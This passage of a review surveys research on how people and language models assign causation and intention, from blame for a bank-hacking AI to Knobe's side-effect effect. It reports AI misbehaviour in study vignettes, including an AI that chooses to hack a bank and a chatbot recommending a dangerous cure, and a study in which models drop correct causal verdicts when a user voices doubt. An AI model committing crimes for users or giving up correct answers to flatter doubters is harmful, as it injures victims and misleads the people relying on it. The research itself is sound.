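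In the first row, Henry gets a higher causal rating than the AI, although the AI does the hacking and comes later in the chain. Ben, however, was rated higher than Adam. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that Ben could have refused, while people see the AI as passing on Henry's decision much as a mechanism would. If the AI reliably obeys, Henry's order is also a robust cause of the theft.

Autonomy can't fully explain the ratings. The AI in the third row is far more autonomous than the one in the second, because it chooses its goal as well as the means, yet its ratings are almost the same. People seem to care most about who chose to hack the bank. That choice is also evidence of action-intention, and the story in the second row describes the AI as taking the initiative and deciding. The AI's foreseeability rating also rises, from about 52 in the first row to 69 in the second. Because autonomy,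 apparent intention and apparent foresight change together, the experiment can't show which of them raises the causal rating.

Carro and Lagnado conclude from the first and fourth rows that when a human and an AI both intend the harm, people see the human as the stronger cause in either role. The fourth row may have a simpler explanation. If we turn its causal ratings into shares, the human who does the hacking gets about 60 per cent and the AI that gives the order gets about 40. Adam and Ben, who were both human, got 42 and 58 per cent. The comparison is rough because the crimes and methods differed, but it suggests that people treat an AI that gives orders much as they treat a person who does. The first row, where the AI obeys, still needs a special explanation.

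The last row shows a larger difference between humans and machines. A human who responds to a vague request by committing a crime gets a higher causal rating than an AI that does the same, and the AI that made the request is rated only about half as high as Henry was for making it. People may think that a careless request can easily lead an AI to commit a crime, but that a man who robs a bank after a vague suggestion was ready to do so anyway.

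### Developers and parts of systems

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that built the AI. In one version, Henry ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks. Henry got a causal rating of 85.7, the developer 77.9 and the AI 54.3. People thought the developer had been better able than Henry to foresee the harm (80.8 against 71.3), even though Henry had asked for the hack.

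In the other version, the developer neglects its safety tests and Henry only asks for money. People rated the developer and the AI as similarly causal. Henry's rating was lower than in a study without a developer, while the AI's barely changed. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence that adding a person to a story reduces the responsibility assigned to other people but not to the AI. However, the new story also left out Henry's explanation that he wanted the money for a political campaign, and added that he went shopping while the AI worked. In the two studies without a developer, Henry's rating for the same vague request was 42 when the story didn't mention the campaign and 51 when it did, so differences in the wording or the participants may have contributed to the drop in his rating when the developer was added.

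A final study divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, the tool got a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and Henry 25.0. The part that acted was rated a stronger cause than the part that planned, just as Ben was rated a stronger cause than Adam. When Henry had ordered the hack, his rating was 88.7, and the ratings of the two parts, 56.7 and 51.8, did not differ reliably. Describing the AI as two parts lowered Henry's rating from 50.9 to 25.0 when he had asked only for money, but changed it little when he had ordered the hack. A company could perhaps make customers who give vague instructions look less responsible just by describing its product as several components.

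All five studies asked participants from Britain and the United States about a short story involving a bank hack. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence may judge differently. Carro and Lagnado also point out that the story leaves some intentions unclear. For example, a user who orders a hack might be testing the AI's safety, and an AI might suspect that it is being tested.

Results from other kinds of story are mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and another in which people gave AI more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration. In a study of mental health care, people judged humans and AI about equally. Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found in 2021 that people blamed a robot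 less than a human or a company for the same decision about farming.

In some of these studies, people compare a human and a machine that both contributed to one accident. In others, they judge a machine that does what a human might have done. A machine can get most of the blame in the first kind of study and still get less than a human would in the second. The second and last rows of Carro and Lagnado's table show both results. The AI gets more blame than Henry when it chooses to hack (74 against 50), but less than Henry gets when he makes that choice himself (94). Minjoo Joo found in 2024 that people who attributed more of a mind to an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable.

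## Which causes language models pick in the same stories

Psychologists' stories can also test language models. A model can read about the professor's pen or the unoiled machine and answer the same question as the human participants. If it tends to name rule-breakers, or people who acted on purpose, as the cause, it must have learned to do so in training, because nobody programs it to.

### Agency in grammar

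Models could learn this habit from text because a writer's grammar reflects who the writer thinks did what. "She broke it" makes her the agent and suggests she did it directly, "it broke" leaves her out, and "she caused it to break" suggests she did it indirectly, for example by leaving the vase where the cat could reach it. Linguists have long argued that the subject of a verb like "broke" in "she broke it" tends to seem like someone who acts willingly and brings about the result, as Petersen and Almor (2025) explain in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*.

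Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested whether wording changes how much people blame someone for the same event. They gave 236 students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In one, Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", while in the other "the candle toppled". Students who read that she toppled it blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689). Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, found the same in English. In Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment.

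Petersen and Almor ran a similar test with a story about a chatbot that recommends a dangerous home cure. One version made the chatbot the agent, and the other described it more like a tool. Readers with little experience of AI assigned the chatbot more of the responsibility when the story made it the agent. Across all 122 readers, though, the average ratings hardly differed (49.9 and 49.1 out of 100), so this is weaker evidence than the restaurant fire results.

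How people attribute an outcome also affects how they describe it. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use phrasing like "she broke it". A model that learns to predict a writer's wording may therefore also learn something about the writer's judgments about intention.

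Text is less informative about what did *not* cause an event than about what did. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes several studies in which models inferred causal relations where there were none, possibly because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom mention that two events were unrelated.

### Twenty-four papers' worth of stories

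*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of models with people on such stories. Nie and colleagues collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 published papers, and had 25 people answer a yes-or-no question about each. In one story, Lauren and Jane share a computer that usually crashes when two people log on. Company policy gives Lauren the mornings and Jane the afternoons. One morning both log on at nine, and the computer crashes. Of the people asked, 92 per cent said Jane caused the crash.

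Nie and colleagues labelled each story "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" based on people's answers, using "ambiguous" when 40 to 60 per cent said yes. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but on only 43 per cent of the causal stories and 42 per cent of the moral ones. Guessing randomly among the three labels would give about 33 per cent. Larger models generally did better than small ones.

The more informative part of the study looks at what moved the answers. Two experts marked the features of each causal story, such as whether the event was abnormal, which kind of norm was involved, whether the agent knew what would happen, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. The effect of a feature is then a simple difference. For abnormality, it is

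effect = average P(yes) in stories with an abnormal event − average P(yes) in stories with a normal event

For people, this came to about 0.25, so they were 25 percentage points more likely to call an abnormal event a cause. For a model, P(yes) is the probability it gives to answering "yes". The formula comes from surveys in which researchers assign the features at random. Here each story had its own fixed combination of features, so stories about abnormal events may also differ from the others in ways nobody labeled. Any such differences affect people and models alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either number alone.

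OpenAI's text-davinci-003 favoured abnormal events as causes even more than people did, while the smallest models showed no such preference. People gave more weight to broken rules than to unusual events, as did OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1. But text-davinci-003 and the ChatGPT model of the time strongly favoured unusual events over broken rules. In the moral dilemmas, people were more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means to an end, while no model showed a clear preference between the two.

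These differences seem to come from how the larger models weigh facts, such as Jane's breaking a rule, rather than from misreading the stories. Given a few examples, text-davinci-002 could label the features of the causal stories with 85.5 per cent accuracy. Nie and colleagues also read GPT-4's explanations for ten causal stories on which it had disagreed with people, and found none that got the facts wrong.

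### Guessing what a typical person would say

For years, developers compared their models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, one of which tests causal judgment. The causal judgment task has 187 questions, 141 about causes and 46 about intentions. The instructions, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reproduces, ask how "a typical person" would answer, so a model can be right about causation and still get the question wrong.

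*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) uses 142 of the *MoCa* stories in a harder test, where models must answer "ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45 per cent right. It missed 10 of the 48 stories where most people say yes, 24 of the 49 where most say no, and 44 of the 45 ambiguous ones.

One of Gemini's mistakes concerned Alice and Zoe, whose story is much like Lauren and Jane's except that the result is good. When both log on at once, the computer deletes some dangerous spam. Zoe breaks the policy by logging on in the morning, while Alice follows it. Gemini's answer was that Alice was a cause of the deletion, because it required both of them. That is correct by the but-for test, but most people say that Alice did not cause the deletion.

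Apparently the only ambiguous story Gemini got right was about a motion detector that a single person can set off. Suzy and Billy walk in together, and 15 of 25 people said that Billy set it off. Gemini chose "ambiguous" because the detector would have gone off without him. That reason is about whether Billy was a cause, but the question was whether people would disagree.

Extra reasoning didn't help either. GPT-4o scored 54.0 per cent on the whole causal task, which also includes 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 54.0 and 54.5. On a task that involved counting objects in a long list, however, o3-mini scored 90 per cent and GPT-4o 6.5. Taking longer can help a model count more carefully, but logic alone isn't enough to work out how people will judge Alice.

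### Janet, Kate and the unoiled machine

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do better when told which features matter, using a benchmark called HCR-Bench and a procedure for leading models through it. In the paper's main example, Janet works in maintenance, and her job is to oil a factory's machines. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil them but has no duty to. Janet forgets an important machine. Kate notices but doesn't oil it either, and a few days later it breaks down. The question is whether Kate's not oiling the machine caused the breakdown.

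The procedure has the model list the events and then fill in their features:

| Event | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Broke a norm? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet doesn't oil the machine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kate doesn't oil the machine | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If Kate had oiled the machine, it would have kept running, so her omission was necessary. It wasn't sufficient, because Janet could still have oiled it. Fixed rules then use the features to decide whether the omission was a cause. When an outcome needed several events together, an event counts as a cause if it broke a norm or was intended. Kate's omission counts because she knowingly let the machine stop, which matches the benchmark's answer of "yes". In Knobe's earlier story about an unoiled machine, people rated the employee who had no duty to oil it as hardly a cause at all, and the important difference seems to be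 that Kate noticed the problem.

Here, someone counts as having "intended" a bad outcome if they knowingly do something that will foreseeably lead to it, so Kate needn't want the machine to break. Some of the rules' verdicts are also doubtful. If two simultaneous acts were each enough to cause the outcome, the procedure picks the one that bears more responsibility, judging by norms and intention. That presumably favours the rule-breaker, but Icard and colleagues found that people see the rule-breaker as *less* of a cause in such cases.

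HCR-Bench has 1,093 items, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 53.8 per cent.

| Model | Alone | Led through the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 55.0% | 67.2% |

The fixed rules account for most of the improvement. When DeepSeek-R1 listed the events and their features but then reached its own verdict, it scored only 58.9 per cent. This fits the finding from *MoCa* that models can often identify what matters to people without weighing it as people do.

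Part of the improvement also comes from how the test was made. Zhang and colleagues used the same rules to check the answers to the machine-written items, so a model that fills in those features correctly will always get the answer right. The original BIG-Bench Hard questions about causes are a fairer test because their answers come from experiments with people. On those questions, the procedure raised GPT-4's score from 62.5 to 74.6 per cent, although the rules may be partly based on the same stories.

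Zhang and colleagues also gave 100 items to four people, who scored between 60 and 69 per cent, with an average of 65.75. GPT-4 scored 71.8, but this does not show that it judges causes better than people do, because the test counts the majority's answer as correct however close the vote was. In the motion detector story, for example, 15 of 25 people said yes. If "yes" is the correct answer, the other ten are wrong. On such an item, people score 60 per cent on average, while a model that always predicts the majority scores 100. A model can therefore beat the average person on this test by predicting what most people will say.

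People never voted on most of the items. Zhang and colleagues started with 133 stories from BIG-Bench Hard, made 30 more by asking about a different event, and had GPT-4o write the other 930 by moving existing stories into new settings and adding or removing details. Each story GPT-4o wrote kept the answer of the story it was based on. Zhang and colleagues inspected 310 of these and found only two that lacked essential information, but they didn't report new judgments from a large group of people. Small details, such as Kate's noticing, can matter a great deal in these stories.

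All these models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with far stronger ones. Tests of the newest models often cover other kinds of causal question. *CausalDS* (2026), for example, has GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others estimate effects from data, with no agents involved. Yu and colleagues did test judgments about agents in October 2026, but they focused more on responsibility and blame than on which cause a model picks. HCR-Bench scores are therefore a poor guide to how today's best models would answer questions about Kate.

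### Stricter than people

Models also differ from people when there are no agents to judge. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), more than twenty models answered questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. Each question involved two independent causes, either of which could produce an effect, and the task was to judge how likely one event was given the others. The topics were the weather, the economy and society.

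If lightning or a dropped match could each have started a forest fire, someone who learns about the match should think lightning less likely, since the match already explains the fire. Dettki and colleagues looked for this adjustment in students and language models. The students adjusted by only about ten percentage points, and most models adjusted by much more. Unlike most models, the students also tended to treat one cause as a sign of the other, even though the instructions described the two as independent.

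Dettki and colleagues summarised each set of answers with a formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the causes' strengths, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If both strengths are 0.8 and b is 0.1, the probability of the effect is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.82 with one and about 0.96 with both. Most models' answers implied stronger causes, or a smaller b, than the students' answers did. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost as if each stated cause always produced the effect and nothing else could.

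This doesn't mean the models were right and the students wrong. The questions gave no probabilities, so they had no correct numerical answers, and nobody was asked to ignore other causes. The students may have remembered that forest fires can start in many ways. Assuming that a description includes every relevant cause is useful in a logic puzzle but risky in an accident inquiry, where the decisive fact may still be missing.

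Models are less strict when deciding whether there is a cause at all. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Simari and Martinez, 2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to show that a possible cause had any effect. Every model tested inferred causes anyway, as people often do.

### "I suspect you are wrong"

A verdict is also of little use if it changes whenever someone questions it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) asked five models whether pieces of causal reasoning were sound. After every answer, right or wrong, he told the model that he suspected it was wrong and that it should rethink.

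| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also changed all its wrong answers, so it seems to have treated the remark as evidence of a mistake instead of rechecking its reasoning. GPT-5.2 was more selective, correcting 64.9 per cent of its wrong answers while keeping most of its right ones. In a separate test, Chang argued for the faulty reasoning himself, which did less damage than expressing doubt and had almost no effect on most models.

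Chang's items test whether causal claims hold up, not which person caused an accident. Judgments about people could be even less stable, because a model asked about Kate has no proof to check its answer against. A lawyer might be able to get the answer that suits the client by repeatedly asking "are you sure?"

### Stories the models may already have read

Many of these stories were published years ago. For example, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reprints the one about the machine with the red and black wires from BIG-Bench Hard, and the full set of BIG-Bench Hard questions is on a public website with its answers. A model could have seen both the story and the verdict in training.

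Any exposure to the stories in training doesn't seem to have helped the older models much. A model that had memorised the answers ought to score far above GPT-4's 62.5 per cent on the original causal questions. GPT-4 also did about as well on HCR-Bench (63.8 per cent), where most of the stories have new settings, and GPT-4o did slightly better there than on the originals. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the stories, the answers and the papers that explain them, so a high score from one of them would mean little unless it were also tested on new stories with new human verdicts.

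### Should a model share people's biases?

Nie and colleagues call their measure "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because they don't assume that more agreement is better. It clearly is better for some purposes. A lawyer who wants to know how a jury will see an accident needs a model that predicts people's judgments, including the unreasonable ones. But an insurer who uses a model to settle claims shouldn't want it to charge Mrs Smith $246 more because a witness wrote "she toppled the candle", and a doctor shouldn't want a model that concludes a treatment worked as readily as people do.

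The influence of norms is harder to judge, because psychologists disagree about whether it is a bias. Hitchcock and Knobe hold that people name the rule-breaker because the violation is the most useful thing to change. If they are right, a model that names Alice as readily as Zoe gives a worse explanation. Alicke holds that at least some of the effect comes from wanting to blame someone, in which case treating the two alike may be fairer.

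## When an effect counts as brought about intentionally

The procedure that led models through the story of Kate and the unoiled machine classed the breakdown as intended because she saw it coming and let it happen. Many philosophers would say that this confuses intending a result with foreseeing it. The platoon leader could likewise say in his own defence that he meant to finish the exercise quickly and that the workers' injuries were a side effect. Ordinary people also distinguish intended results from side effects, but much less readily when the side effect is harmful.

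### Five components

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, describe how theories of intentional action added conditions over time. Aristotle and Hume required a desire for the outcome and a belief that the act would lead to it. But a basketball player can want to win, believe that a foul would help, and then foul someone by accident. Later philosophers therefore added that the desire and belief must produce an intention to act. A beginner who hits a difficult target with a dart by luck meets all three conditions, yet few people would say he hit it intentionally, so psychologists added skill as a fourth.

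In 1997, Malle and Knobe asked students to write down what it means to do something intentionally. Their answers contained these four components and a fifth, awareness:

- a desire for an outcome
- a belief that the action will lead to that outcome
- an intention to perform the action
- the skill to perform it
- awareness of performing it

Malle and Knobe also found that people distinguish intending something from doing it intentionally. If someone intends to make a coin land on heads and it does, people say he did so intentionally only if they have evidence that he can control the toss.

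People apply the concept of intentionality consistently even without a definition. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications of Malle and Knobe's first study, with 46 and 817 participants. Participants agreed closely on how intentional various behaviours were, and giving them a definition made no detectable difference.

The platoon leader's order to shell A has all five components. The injuries do not, because he expected them but did not desire them. On this account, he ordered the strike intentionally but did not injure the workers intentionally.

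### Intended or only foreseen

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house's tank, knowing that someone has poisoned the water. If he just wants his wages and doesn't care about the poison, then in her view he intentionally fills the tank but does not intentionally supply poisoned water. Her test is what he could truthfully answer when asked why he is doing it, and his answer would not include the poison.

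The philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as plans a person is committed to. Suppose one general bombs a military target although civilians will die, while another bombs the civilians to demoralise the enemy. If the civilians leave the area, only the second general has to change his plan. But Bratman also thought that people sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. Another philosopher, Alfred Mele, argued in 2001 that nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally.

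The distinction matters in ethics because of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an act with good and bad effects can be permissible if the agent intends only the good ones and doesn't use the bad ones as a means, and if the good outweighs the bad.

### A counterfactual definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define the distinction mathematically. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of an act if they would not have performed the act had it made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that people choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to the agent of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

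A standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose the person at the lever cares only about minimizing deaths. To test whether they intend one of the results of pulling the lever, we imagine that this result will happen whether or not they pull it, and ask whether they would still have a reason to pull the lever.

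| | Deaths if he pulls | Deaths if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The situation as it is | 1 | 5 |
| The man on the side track dies either way | 1 | 6 |
| The five people survive either way | 1 | 0 |

Pulling the lever would still be the better choice if the man on the side track were going to die anyway, so the agent isn't pulling it to kill the man. But the agent would have no reason to pull it if the five people were going to survive anyway. The agent therefore intends to save the five, and the man's death is a side effect.

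In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People usually judge pulling the lever less permissible here than in the standard case, although the same number of people live and die. By the definition, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man, since the agent would have no reason to pull the lever if the trolley were going to hit the man and stop anyway. The agent still doesn't intend the man's death, because the trolley would stop even if the man survived.

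This result depends on giving the collision and the death separate variables. If one variable stands for both, the same definition implies that the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think a single variable suits an agent who can't imagine the man surviving the collision. But letting the result depend on the choice of variables leaves a loophole, because a general who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy could say that he only needed them to seem dead. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and choosing the variables carefully does not solve it without a principle for choosing them.

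The rough definition also fails when an agent has two reasons, each sufficient. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the other way round, so the rough definition implies that he intends neither death. The full definition therefore fixes outcomes in groups:

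EU(act) ≤ EU(best alternative, with the group of outcomes fixed as the act would leave them)

An agent intends to affect every outcome in the smallest group that, if guaranteed anyway, would give some alternative action at least as much expected utility as the one it chose. Suppose Louis plants a bomb that kills Rufus and Sibella. If we ignore the risk of prison, planting it is worth 100 to him. Doing nothing would be worth only 50 if Rufus's death were guaranteed, but 100 if both deaths were, so he intends both. If he cared only about killing Rufus, guaranteeing that one death would be enough, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

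A surgeon who operates on a dying patient wants to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the death if the patient dies during the operation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends the best of the outcomes he thought possible. By this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be a better word.

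Which effects count as intended also depends on the alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if everyone expected him to take another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her.

The definition also gives the right answer for Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens at the thought of dropping the man on his rope. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no other option at that moment, so he didn't intend to let go. But the answer depends on assuming that we already know which of his movements were up to him, which is what made the example difficult.

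### What observers can infer

To apply the definition, an observer has to know what the agent values. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, had already extended inverse planning to infer values and intentions together:

P(intention, values | action) ∝ P(action | intention) × P(intention | values) × P(values)

"Values" covers both the agent's desires and the norm the agent follows, either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count for more. The model simulates many agents with different desires and norms, discards those who would have acted differently from the agent being judged, and counts how many of the rest intended to kill. Its starting assumption is that few people want anyone dead.

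To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had a hundred people read trolley stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in eleven combinations. Participants said whether Hank threw the switch to kill the people on the side track, whether he threw it to save the people on the main track, and whether throwing it was permissible.

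In every version, people thought it more likely that Hank wanted to save someone than to kill someone. They most suspected him of wanting to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. It is hard to see why he would let two strangers die to save one other person, unless he wanted the two dead. If the person he saved was his brother, there is a more innocent explanation, and participants judged the act more permissible.

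The model's predictions correlated 0.97 with people's answers. It had five adjustable numbers, one of which counted the brother's life as equal to thirty strangers' lives, but a version with three still reached 0.95. To predict what people would find permissible, the model gave inferred intention a weight of 0.8 and the number of lives a weight of 0.2. But Hank always has some reason to care who lives or dies, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge someone who is indifferent to a side effect.

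### The chairman who didn't care

The best-known experiment on indifferent agents is by Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

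Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same asymmetry in a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill to capture it and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77 per cent of people said he had put them there intentionally, but only 30 per cent said he had intentionally moved them out of the line of fire when the order had that effect.

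The chairman intends neither the harm nor the help under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because he would have started the programme whatever it did to the environment. Malle and Knobe's five components give the same result, because he desires neither. People agree that he doesn't help the environment intentionally, but they say that he does harm it intentionally. Mele changed his mind about side effects after seeing an early version of Knobe's paper.

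The definition may still describe what people mean by "intention". Knobe and Burra (2006) report in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that people use this word according to the agent's state of mind, while their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour was good or bad. This is close to Bratman's view that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it. Because people use the two words differently, experiments that ask "Did he intend to harm it?" can't be compared directly with experiments that ask "Did he harm it intentionally?"

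The asymmetry replicates well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts, both successful. In the larger one, Many Labs 2, nearly 8,000 people rated from 1 to 7 how intentionally the chairman had harmed or helped the environment. The average ratings were 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. This difference was somewhat larger than the one Knobe found, relative to the spread of the answers.

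The effect may not be universal. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, used a similar story about farming, in which the decision-maker was a company's chief executive or a village's High Chief. Participants in the United States, South Korea and one of two groups in Mexico clearly showed the usual asymmetry. The other Mexican group and participants in Honduras and Costa Rica leaned the same way. But Samoans called the good side effect intentional more often than the bad one, and people in Vanuatu tended to do so too, though that result was not statistically reliable.

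Robbins and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker's status may explain the reversal. The Samoan and Vanuatu versions were about a chief, and people may assume that a chief wants his village's land to flourish, whatever he says. But the Costa Rican version was also about a chief, and the answers there leaned toward the usual pattern. This suggests that the chief's role alone doesn't produce the reversal, though the evidence isn't strong because there were only 21 Costa Rican participants.

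### Why harm and help differ

People gave the agents in Knobe's two stories a lot of blame for harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) but little praise for help (1.4). In a second paper that year, *Intentional action in folk psychology*, Knobe concluded from four more experiments that judgments of good and bad play some role in the concept of intentional action itself. If so, people don't always decide whether an act was intentional before they judge it morally.

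Critics replied that the wish to blame affects what people say, not what they mean by "intentionally". Some think people stretch the facts because they want to blame the chairman, as Alicke proposed they do when judging causes. Others think people avoid saying "not intentionally" because it would sound like an excuse. In 2021, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood gave people another way to condemn the chairman by asking whether he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. People tended to agree, and the asymmetry disappeared.

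Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler argue in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that people may have agreed with that statement just to condemn the chairman, while disagreeing with its first half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements. Of these people, 52 per cent ranked first the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21 per cent ranked first the statement that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. Both statements condemn him, so a wish to avoid excusing him can't easily explain why more people chose the first. Robbins and colleagues also cite a study in which people with brain damage that impairs their emotions showed the usual asymmetry, so the asymmetry doesn't seem to depend on a normal emotional reaction.

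Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle made the most direct challenge in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010). They thought the yes-or-no question forced people to choose a word that didn't fit. When people could choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done, they distinguished bringing about a bad side effect knowingly from doing so intentionally, and they rarely said the agent had done it intentionally. In other studies, people judged an outcome more intentional the more the agent seemed to want it.

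This shows that people prefer another word to "intentionally" for what the chairman did. They may still think "intentionally" applies, since someone can do a thing both knowingly and intentionally. The finding also doesn't explain why people answer differently in the two versions. If they say "intentionally" because nobody has offered them "knowingly", they should say it in the help version too, where the chairman knew just as much.

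Dean Pettit and Knobe propose that people judge an attitude against a default, just as they call room-temperature coffee cold but beer at the same temperature warm. People expect a decent chairman to be somewhat opposed to harming the environment and somewhat in favour of helping it. Compared with these defaults, an indifferent chairman is unusually willing to harm it and unusually unwilling to help it. This would also explain why people show the same asymmetry when asked what the chairman decided or was in favour of.

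Quillien and German offer a causal definition instead. An agent did something intentionally to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it in the usual way, through a decision. Suppose a king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would like a bridge, and they build it without asking him. His wish caused the bridge to be built, but he didn't build it intentionally, because he never decided to have it built.

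The definition uses norms, which also affect which cause people name, to explain the chairman's case. People compare his indifference with the attitude he ought to have had. If he had cared about the environment as he should, he would have rejected the harmful programme, so his indifference caused the harm. But he would have approved the helpful programme anyway, so his indifference made no difference to that outcome.

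Quillien and German tested the account in six studies. People's ratings of whether the agent's attitude caused a side effect showed the same asymmetry as their ratings of intentionality. When a desire led to its outcome by a strange route, people gave low ratings for both causation and intentionality. People also said agents could do something intentionally while barely believing it would work, which is a problem for the five-component account. In the fifth study, the effect of breaking a norm depended on how the causes combined, as theories of causal selection predict.

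The causal account covers more of the evidence than the others. It doesn't assume that people want to blame the agent, which is an advantage because some similar cases involve no wrongdoing. For example, people say that a man who pays an extra dollar for a larger drink pays it intentionally, though paying more isn't his goal. If he had minded enough about the dollar, he would have bought the smaller drink. The reversal in Samoa is harder to explain this way. Doing so would require evidence of what Samoans think a chief wants and ought to want, and the default-attitude account would require similar evidence.

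### Bill's gadget

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports an early test of a language model on Knobe's story, in which GPT-3.5 answered the praise and blame questions hundreds of times. The model gave the harmful chairman the maximum blame every time and the helpful one the maximum praise in 99.2 per cent of runs, whereas people give the helpful chairman hardly any praise.

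Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether models rate harmful side effects as more intentional than good ones, and looked for the source of this asymmetry inside the models. They used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally he caused the deaths, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). Each model rated every story 283 times, with some randomness in its output.

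Raimondi and colleagues compared three models before and after fine-tuning. They took the human ratings from an earlier study.

| | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
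| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

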